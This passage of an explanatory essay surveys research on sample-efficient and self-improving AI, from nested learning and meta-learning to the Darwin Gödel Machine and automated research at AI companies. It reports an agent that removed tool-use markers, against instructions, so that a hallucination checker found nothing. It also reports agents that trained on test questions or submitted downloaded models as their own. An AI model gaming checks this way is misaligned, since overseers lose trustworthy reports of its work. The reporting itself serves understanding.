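*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) built on this idea in a model called Hope. Small memories inside Hope compute the keys, values, learning rate and forgetting rate, and all of them keep changing as the model reads. Each memory also generates its own target values.

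Hope then passes the result through a chain of blocks that update at different frequencies. A block with interval C collects gradients for C tokens and applies them together:

θ ← θ − η × (sum of the last C gradients)

A fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. A slower block may still hold that material, and the researchers argue that it can return to the fast block through the fast block's starting weights. They describe an ordinary transformer as having only the two extremes, attention that adapts to every token and other weights that never change after training.

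They trained Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and ran other designs under the same conditions. It did better than a transformer on general tests and worse at exact recall:

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on common-sense and language tests | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Finding a number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
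| Finding a long identification code in 16,000 tokens | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% |
| Extracting details from documents (FDA benchmark) | 67.3% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

The blocks with different frequencies account for little of the general improvement. Removing them lowered average accuracy from 58.1% to 57.3%, while using fixed weights to compute the values lowered it to 55.1%.

The blocks may matter more for continual learning. Behrouz and colleagues had models learn Manchu and Kalamang in context, one after the other, then translate from both. A model with ordinary in-context learning did far worse than when it learned each language separately. Hope with three extra memory levels learned the languages in sequence and nearly matched the ordinary model's results from learning them separately. The team also added the blocks to existing Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on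 another 15 billion tokens. These models learned new categories of text better than models protected by elastic weight consolidation.

Hope's most striking result was good performance on inputs of up to 10 million tokens, but it was first fine-tuned on the kind of task the benchmark uses. GPT-4, which failed at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, was not fine-tuned this way. According to the Hope paper, small models, including Hope, can do much worse without this fine-tuning.

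Later work has extended Hope's design, but no independent replication of its language results appears to have been published. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying part to images and limits its step sizes to keep it stable. *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) studies collaborative training of such memories.

### What remains after the session

If the bookkeeping model had such layers, Monday's correction would change their weights. But a new conversation on Tuesday would start from the original weights, so the model would repeat the mistake. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as in-context learning for this reason, and write that the knowledge "does not persist once the current context is removed".

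Software could save the changed weights on Monday evening and load them on Tuesday. Unlike a saved cache of keys and values, this file wouldn't grow. But this would only extend the session. The same limited memory would also have to hold every later correction, and the corrections still wouldn't change the rest of the network.

Di Nepi and colleagues approximated a longer session by freezing most of their model and letting only its memory keep learning from new text. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and then it slowly declined. They suspect the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. Their model was very small, but the problem could affect any system that updates only some of its parts.

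Hope's slower blocks are meant to move knowledge into more lasting weights, and Behrouz and colleagues want models that no longer separate training from use. Their tests cover long inputs and short series of tasks, which is still far less than months of work in a job.

### Starting weights that learn quickly

A network that restarts from the same weights every session depends heavily on those weights. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, trained a model so that it would learn well from whatever it read next. During use, an inner loop takes gradient steps on the text so far:

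Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η × gradient of the next-token loss

During training, an outer loop adjusts the starting weights, W₀, to lower the average loss over these steps. This requires gradients of gradients, because a change to W₀ alters every later update.

In a toy version with no attention, inner updates barely helped when they started from ordinary weights. When they started from weights prepared by the outer loop, the model predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

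The full version uses attention over the latest 8,000 tokens and updates part of the last quarter of its layers after every 1,000 tokens. Updating after fewer tokens made training unstable and used the hardware poorly. Each of these layers also has a frozen counterpart, which protects what the model learned in pretraining. With 3 billion weights, the model made as good use of contexts up to 128,000 tokens as a model with full attention, and was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens.

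However, it couldn't recall exact details from text outside its attention window. These are its results at finding a number:

| Length of text | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Window only, no updates | 100% | 43% | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| Window and weight updates | 99% | 43% | 28% | 16% | 5% |
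| Full attention | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The success rates roughly follow the share of text inside the window, so the updates apparently stored nothing about the number. The updates did help the model predict ordinary text, which mostly requires knowing the subject, style and recurring names. A number unrelated to its surroundings contributes very little to the average next-token loss. A supervisor's correction is more meaningful than a random number, but it may also be a single sentence among thousands of tokens.

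### Learning to learn from a few examples

The same two-level idea can prepare a network for many separate tasks. Its best-known form is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. For each practice task i, the inner loop takes a step from shared starting weights θ:

θᵢ = θ − α × gradient of Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then looks for the θ that minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ)

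It measures this loss on further examples from the same task, so the starting weights have to lead to learning that generalises.

Good starting weights can make one small step enough, as in a tiny model whose answer is a × b × x. In every practice task, x is 1 and the right answer c is either 1 or −1. The weight b starts at 0, and the inner loop changes only b, with a step size of 0.01. One example moves b to 0.01 × a × c, so the answer becomes 0.01 × a² × c. With a = 1, this is only 1% of c, but the outer loop can learn a = 10, which makes the answer exactly c after one step.

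The outer loop's starting weights make learning fast on the tasks it was trained on, but they make a new task with x = 2 impossible to learn. The first step takes the answer from 0 to 4c, the second takes it to −8c, and the error keeps growing.

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on photographs. After seeing one photograph from each of five new categories, their network classified 48.7% of further photographs correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. The network had first trained on about 240,000 practice tasks built from 38,400 labelled photographs in 64 other categories.

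*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2020) found that MAML worked mostly because the network learned useful visual features in the outer loop. When the inner loop could change only the last layer, accuracy was 46.7%, almost the same as the 46.9% measured for full MAML. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen et al., 2019) trained models on general photographs and tested them on species of birds. With five pictures per species, MAML got 51% right, while ordinary pretraining followed by training a new last layer got 66%.

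### Learning without changing any weights

A recurrent network can also learn how to learn by trial and error. It has an internal state h, which it updates at every step from the latest observation, action and reward:

h ← f(h, observation, last action, last reward; θ)

An outer loop trains the network's weights θ with ordinary RL on many related tasks. θ then stays fixed, and the network adapts to a new task only through changes in its hidden state h. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated this in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), and Duan and colleagues developed a similar method the same year.

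In one experiment, the network chose between two slot machines with unknown odds. It learned to try both and then settle on the better one within 100 pulls, and it did this about as well as standard algorithms for such problems. It trained on 20,000 games of 100 pulls each, or 2 million pulls.

In-context learning in language models has the same structure on a far larger scale, with pretraining on trillions of tokens as the outer loop. A model that learns a bookkeeping rule from one sentence looks extremely data-efficient only if its pretraining data isn't counted, and it learns this quickly only when the task resembles tasks it was trained on.

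### Learned optimisers

Outer loops can also train the update rule itself. A learned optimiser replaces the usual step, −η × gradient, with the output of another network:

change in θ = g(gradient, recent gradients; φ)

The outer loop adjusts the update rule's parameters, φ, so that networks trained with the rule reach a low loss quickly. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an optimiser this way in 2016, and it beat standard methods on small problems similar to those it was trained on. It also worked on somewhat larger networks, but failed when they changed the network's activation function.

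*VeLO* (2022) was a much larger attempt to build a general optimiser. Metz and colleagues trained it on thousands of network-training problems, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation, equivalent to one of Google's AI chips running for over 300 years. They reported that it usually trained networks faster than a tuned standard optimiser, without being tuned itself.

Rezk and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on an independent set of problems and found that it did need tuning for each problem and didn't reduce the loss faster than its competitors. Developers choose optimisers to save computation, so even a successful one would not necessarily let a model learn from fewer examples.

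### A reinforcement-learning rule found by machine

The strongest result so far comes from reinforcement learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an outer loop to find the agents' learning rule.

Each agent outputs probabilities for its next action, along with extra predictions that have no fixed meaning at the start. A second network takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input and produces targets for these outputs, and the agent takes gradient steps towards those targets. The outer loop changes the second network so that agents trained on its targets earn more reward. This process can therefore determine what the extra outputs predict, where a human designer might have specified future reward.

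The researchers ran this process on 57 Atari games. Agents using the discovered rule averaged 13.86 over the middle half of their scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's performance. This was higher than MuZero and other leading methods. The rule also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to discover it.

The rule transferred much better than earlier learned rules, but its transfer depended on the practice games. A rule discovered with the same method on simple grid worlds did considerably worse on Atari. Increasing the number of practice environments from 57 to 103 produced a rule that did better on several unfamiliar tasks.

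Finding the best Atari rule took about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total. The researchers say this equals only about three ordinary experiments on all 57 games, and may be less than human designers would use. The rule helps agents reach higher scores, but each new agent still has to play for hundreds of millions of frames, far more than a person who learns a game in two hours.

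The outer loop learned the rule for computing updates, but people still chose the games, the reward and the kind of network that could represent the rule. The rule stays fixed once the outer loop ends, so an agent that uses it doesn't keep improving how it learns.

### A controller for learning by watching and doing

Dupoux and colleagues propose a more complete learner with three parts. System A learns by observation, as an infant does when it gets used to the sounds of its language. System B learns by action, as a child does when it learns to walk. System M controls which of the two learns, and from what.

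Each way of learning can make up for a weakness in the other. System B can use predictions learned from observation to make fewer blind attempts. Action can give System A more useful data, for example when the learner turns to look at something it can't yet predict. A robot learning to open a jar might watch a person, try the movement itself, and watch again when its attempt fails.

System M receives simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or low energy, rather than the images or movements themselves. It uses these signals to open or close connections between the two systems and a store of past experience. At rest, it could disconnect the senses and replay memories for both systems to learn from.

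Dupoux and colleagues want System M to stay fixed during the learner's life. They think evolution mostly built this kind of control into animals, and that a fixed controller can still support advanced methods such as learning from a teacher. An outer loop would play the part of evolution by trying different starting designs φ, running each learner through a simulated life, and keeping the designs that led to good results. People would supply only the simulated environments and the measure of success.

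That outer loop would take a huge amount of computation, because a whole life counts as one data point. The researchers estimate that it would need millions of lives, each with millions of experiences, or at least a trillion experiences in total. They add that the environments would have to be realistic and run faster than real time. If everything worked, the finished learner might need as little data as a child, but only after the outer loop had done for it what evolution did for the child.

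### Sutton's OaK architecture

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, presented a different plan in 2025. His proposed system, OaK (Options and Knowledge), would learn everything from its own experience while running. Every part would keep learning, with no separate outer loop over simulated lives.

Sutton wants each weight to have its own learning rate, which the system adjusts as it goes. In 1992 he published an early method for doing this in linear learners. The method raises a weight's learning rate when several successive updates push the weight in the same direction, and lowers the rate when the updates keep reversing. A bookkeeping system might then learn quickly from the supplier's name and slowly from the colour of the invoice.

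OaK would also invent its own goals. A household robot might go through these steps:

1. It notices a useful feature of its situation, such as standing beside an open door.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of acting together with a condition for stopping.
4. It learns to predict where the option will leave it and how much reward it will collect on the way.
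5. It uses these predictions to plan, treating "get to an open door" as a single step.

The plans then show which features are useful, and the cycle repeats with more complex ones. This could save data, because the robot would reuse skills instead of learning each errand from scratch. But a robot that learns only from its own experience starts without the knowledge that pretraining provides. Sutton acknowledges that his proposal needs deep networks that can learn continually without breaking down, and better ways to create new features.

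| Proposed part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Observation that supports action (Dupoux and colleagues) | Programs such as MuZero and Dreamer combine learned predictions with planning, mainly in games and simulations |
| A controller that directs all learning (Dupoux and colleagues) | Separate pieces, such as software that replays the most surprising experiences first |
| An outer loop over whole lives (Dupoux and colleagues) | Meta-learning on much smaller problems |
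| A learning rate for every weight (OaK) | Sutton's method for linear learners, and later extensions |
| Deep networks that keep learning (OaK) | Partial solutions such as continual backpropagation, which Sutton helped develop |
| Options with predictions for planning (OaK) | Demonstrations in fairly simple environments |

Nobody has built either system as a whole. Dupoux and colleagues call theirs a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners with a broad range of abilities are probably decades away.

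## AI systems that rewrite their own code and training procedures

Dupoux's and Sutton's proposed learners would still follow basic rules that people wrote. Schmidhuber's older proposal, *Gödel Machines* (2003), describes a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, if it first proved that the change was worth making.

### Proof before every change

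A Gödel machine runs two procedures side by side. One deals with the outside world, for example by ordinary reinforcement learning. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the rewards, and whatever is known about the environment. The machine's goal is its expected utility:

u = expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life

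The searcher produces possible rewrites together with attempted proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current program)

The right-hand side covers everything the current program might do later, including finding a better rewrite. A proof of the inequality therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. The machine may replace u, but only if the replacement is better by the standard of the old u.

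Some of these proofs are easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of proving the value of a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes hardly any time to make. But the machine has to pass up some useful changes because it can't prove they are useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove.

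In practice, the axioms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a proposed change would make the bookkeeping model keep every correction for two years. Nobody knows how to write axioms that determine whether this helps, because that depends on which suppliers the model will encounter, what the supervisor will want, and how a network with billions of weights will respond to longer notes.

The search is also extremely slow. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives each program w a share of time equal to its prior probability:

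P(w) = 1 / K^(length of w)

K is the number of available instructions. If a program w would find the proof in f steps, the search takes about f / P(w) steps. With K = 10 and a program 30 instructions long, the search takes at least 10³⁰ steps. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need over 30,000 years. Schmidhuber leaves the factor 1 / P(w) out of his proof that the search is optimal, because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could speed up its own search only after finding a proof that the faster version was better.

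### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test each change instead of proving that it helps. Their system improves a coding agent, which is a language model with a harness that lets it read, write and run code. Changing the harness is itself a coding task, so they assume that a better coder will also be better at improving itself.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single agent with two tools, a command line and a basic file editor. Each round works as follows:

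1. Software picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads a record of one of the parent's failures and describes an improvement, in the form of a task for a programmer.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, and automatic tests score it.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

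The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be next. This gives unpromising designs a chance to lead somewhere. The ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored lower than their own parents.

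After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the first one:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| The same agents with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, on the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, on the full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

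SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. The two Polyglot rows show how much a search can inflate the score of the agent it selects. The first agent did about equally well on the 50 tasks and the full benchmark, but the best agent scored seven points lower on the full benchmark, probably because the search had partly selected for luck on the 50 tasks.

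Zhang and colleagues also made the comparison missing from Zhang and Li's experiment with weight edits. They ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, however good its offspring became. Progress levelled off sooner, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. A version without the archive, in which each change built on the latest working version, also did worse. But although all the runs had the same number of rounds, one two-week run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while each comparison run cost about $10,000.

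The system discovered how to edit a file by replacing particular lines instead of rewriting the whole file, and how to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best. These changes make better use of the model's existing abilities without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the scripts that train its model, but they left this out because training is expensive and complicated. They also did not let the system change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

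### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the same system a different goal, which was to stop the agents from writing out supposed output from tools they hadn't used, as Claude sometimes did. The harness marked every real tool use. If those marks appeared in the model's own text, the checking software counted the text as made up.

One agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that added the marks, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checking code then had nothing to detect. Another agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. The checking code was hidden from the agents during this run, and cheating was more common when they could see it.

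Zhang and colleagues looked for similar tricks in the main experiment and found none, although o1's instructions there included the private tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported other flaws in SWE-bench. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, from the same human-checked version that Zhang and colleagues used, and at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

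Both faults make 50% a poor estimate of how well the agent writes software. They matter less for the comparison between the first agent and the best one, since both used the same model and tests. However, a better harness could also help a model use a memorised solution. The gains on Polyglot add useful evidence, because that benchmark is less well known and less likely to be in the training data. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

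Later systems loosen some of the fixed rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. AIDE² accepts a new version only if it wins on private tasks, which makes it harder for a version to be accepted through luck or by fitting the test.

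### Making the next model cheaper to train

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, had a small effect on the training of the Gemini models it uses. A person gives it a program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies code that scores the result. The Gemini models then propose changes, and the system stores promising versions in a database and builds on them in later rounds.

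One of these programs was a kernel, the low-level code for a calculation that the chip performs constantly. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The two figures imply that this kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Running a calculation 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%, of its time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even if the kernel had taken no time, training time would have fallen by only about 5%. The same limit applies to automated research, because speeding up one part of the work leaves the other parts as slow as before.

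Gemini helped make later versions of Gemini cheaper to train, so the self-improvement loop is real. But the faster kernel performs the same calculation on the same data, so the model learns the same amount from each example as before.

### Agents that train models

Other agents write the training code or choose the data. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model. After each edit, the model trains for five minutes, and the agent keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. In about 700 attempts, the agent found roughly 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. Together they reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

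*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a harder job. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, one H100 chip and ten hours to make the model good at a particular benchmark. The agent has to find or create the data, write the code and run the training. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' own developers.

Those developers had far more time and computation, but they were also trying to make models that are good at many things. When an agent could concentrate on one skill, it sometimes did better than the developers. One agent got a Gemma model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. The agents date from early 2026 or before, so current ones would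 probably do better.

Zhang and Li mention systems with narrower choices. In MetaRSI, a model picks from a limited range of recipes for training LoRA adapters, and training restarts from the original model each time. In SIA, a separate agent decides whether to change the harness or update the weights by RL. In both systems, people still wrote the algorithm that computes the update.

All these tasks come with a score, whereas a researcher also has to decide what is worth measuring. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using questions from two then unpublished machine-learning papers so that the agents couldn't have read the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the resulting research and rejected both attempts. A run with GPT-5.6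 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that writing and running experiments was no longer the main difficulty.

### How much research the companies have automated

AI companies have also published measures of how much of their own research is automated. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

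Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% represents human working time, and Claude's part now takes people no time, the same staff could finish at most 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check the results.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

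Anthropic made a stronger statement in November, when it amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that the filing warned that AI might very soon speed up the company's research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had written over 90% of its new code and that its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, had exceeded its payroll since April.

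A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, which is a reason to include even uncertain ones. The other two figures measure how much the company uses Claude, and heavy use doesn't guarantee faster research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output that its researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed.

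A commenter on Kwa's post considered a case where research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half the time. If coding then took no time, researchers could spend all their time on the other work, so they would produce twice as much research and need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would therefore mean either that the proportions aren't fixed or that much of the extra code adds little. Another commenter described the second possibility, where a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

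### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR was already wary of such claims. In a study using data from early 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, although the developers believed they had worked faster. It began a larger study in August 2025, but METR (2026) concluded in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about the risk from automated research and found that a small staff survey gave that case little support.

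On 5 November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the investigation at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

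The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 slightly earlier, and the estimate rose when METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

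Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, the pace of research rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would then have been 1.2, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast.

The interviews suggest that Claude mostly assists people rather than replacing them. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings. He said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

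Staff gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Still, the two figures can both be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the whole would take

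0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time, which is a doubling of the pace.

The doubling is also open to doubt. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where progress may be faster than elsewhere, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which train by RL to work through a problem before answering. People can speed up progress by inventing a new method like this, without automating any research. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

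Outsiders can't check how METR weighed these explanations, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR doesn't accept payment for its work but receives model access from the companies it evaluates. Its conclusion didn't favour Anthropic, though. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

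### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain, like the gain from a better programming language, or an early stage of recursive self-improvement, in which each better model speeds up work on the next. In July 2026, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a paper that models whether such feedback could sustain itself.

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let A stand for how good the algorithms are, and assume that

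growth rate of A ∝ (research effort)^λ / A^β

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as people use up the easy ones. If AI does all the research, and doubling A also doubles the effective research effort, then each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by

2^(λ − β)

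With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, this is 1.15. Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating.

But research also needs computers for experiments. Suppose computing power is fixed and matters as much as the researchers do, so that doubling A raises total effort only by a factor of √2. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.35 − 0.5), or 0.90, and progress slows. These exponents are illustrative, but they show that the same AI researchers can produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much research relies on computing power for experiments.

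METR saw no significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the limits changed several times as more information came in. The published version leaves out its analysis of these limits. Mowshowitz considers the situation alarming and quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's index in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027. The index had reached only about a quarter by August, so the extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first.

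### Automating research first

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency, so that models can learn jobs they can't easily be trained to do now. Patel leaves open whether models that learn inefficiently could do this.

An inefficient process can produce an efficient learner, as evolution did over billions of years. The outer loop that found DeepMind's RL rule also needed billions of steps. Much AI research suits current models because small training runs are easy to repeat in software.

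The difficulty is that research itself requires learning from few examples. A company makes a handful of its largest training runs each year, and the results don't always match predictions from smaller runs. Experienced researchers learn from these surprises which results from small runs to trust. A model that needs thousands of examples to learn this judgement won't get them. Byrnes's doubt about new concepts also applies, since a better way of learning might not be a variation on anything in the training data.

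Faster research could also leave sample efficiency unchanged. A company that wants higher benchmark scores next month can have its agents build more RL tasks and write more training text. Patel thinks most recent progress has come about this way. As evidence, he cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can train on a public model's outputs, but they can't learn the details of its training method from those outputs, so he concludes that data must matter more. His argument isn't conclusive, because methods also spread through papers and staff who change jobs. But if he is right, even a real doubling of the pace at Anthropic might come largely from producing data faster.

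### What the experiments would cost

Small experiments on sample efficiency are cheap. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Take a model with 300 million weights that makes 16 passes through 200 million tokens, the amount of text that Kim and colleagues used in their experiments:

6 × (3 × 10⁸) × (3.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second finishes this run in about four hours. At $2.50 an hour, the run costs $10, so an agent could test 10,000 ideas for around $100,000. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about a million times as much computation and costs about $10 million. A company could test only a few ideas at that size, and would have to choose them using results from small runs, which may be misleading.

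Learning on the job is harder to test because the tests take time as well as money. In a test of whether a model keeps improving over six months of work, extra chips allow more trials at once, but they can't make customers reply sooner. Simulated jobs would be faster, but Reed's doubts about simulation would apply to them.

None of the systems in this section has yet demonstrated a clear saving in data:

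| System | What the AI changes | Measured result | Data needed for the same performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness | More coding tasks solved | No training took place |
| AlphaEvolve | Low-level code used in training | 1% less training time | Unchanged |
| autoresearch | Training code for a small model | 11% less time to match GPT-2 | Not measured separately |
| *PostTrainBench* agents | Training data and code | Better than the official model on some single skills | Not measured |
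| Claude at Anthropic | Many parts of research, mostly as an assistant | Pace roughly doubled | Anthropic showed METR internal figures, but no public figure appears to exist |

The autoresearch result could include a gain in data efficiency. A model that reaches the same performance in less time may have learned more from each token or processed the tokens faster. Telling these apart would require limiting the number of tokens instead of the training time.

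Even with such a limit, an agent could appear to save data without improving how the model learns. For example, an agent in the BabyLM competition could write the 100 million words of training text itself, producing an ideal textbook from what its own model had learned from trillions of tokens. The small model would seem to learn from very little data, but it would be benefiting indirectly from those trillions of tokens. A fair test would give the agent a fixed collection of human text, let it change only the learning method, and then try that method on a second collection the agent had never seen.

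## Where a self-improving system gets new information

If a model wrote an ideal textbook and then trained on it, it might not learn anything, because everything in the book would have come from its own weights.

### The limit on information

Information theory makes this worry precise. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In the earlier example with eight possible dating rules, a note that names the right rule carries 3 bits of information about it, and a weather report carries none.

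Training a model on its own output forms a chain:

world X → data D → model Z → synthetic data D′ → new model Z′

Each item depends only on the one before it, apart from random numbers that have nothing to do with the world. The data processing inequality says that in such a chain

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; D′) ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

so no step can add information about the world. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. They write the information that D and Z carry together in two ways:

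I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D)
I(X; D, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The training software computes Z from D alone, so Z adds no information about X once D is known, and I(X; Z | D) = 0. Therefore I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z). Since I(X; D | Z) can't be negative, I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

Suppose nobody has told the bookkeeping model which rule the supplier wants. If it writes a million practice invoices and trains on all of them, it will still have 0 bits of information about the rule. Some of the invoices will follow the rule by chance, but nothing marks them as correct.

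A signal S from outside the chain changes the limit to

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

The last term is the information about the world that the signal provides and the model didn't already contain. S could be a test suite, a proof checker or a phone call to a supplier. A single pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information.

The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues briefly describe a model that inferred requirements from a conversation, such as being concise, and judged whether replies met them. They trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer replies each time, until it rejected nearly all of them, although the replies had never changed.

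### What computation can add

The inequality measures information but not the work needed to use it. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so in this sense anyone who knows the number has all the information about them, but they still have to work to find 83 and 97. A model trained on the results of such work could get better at factoring without learning anything new about the world.

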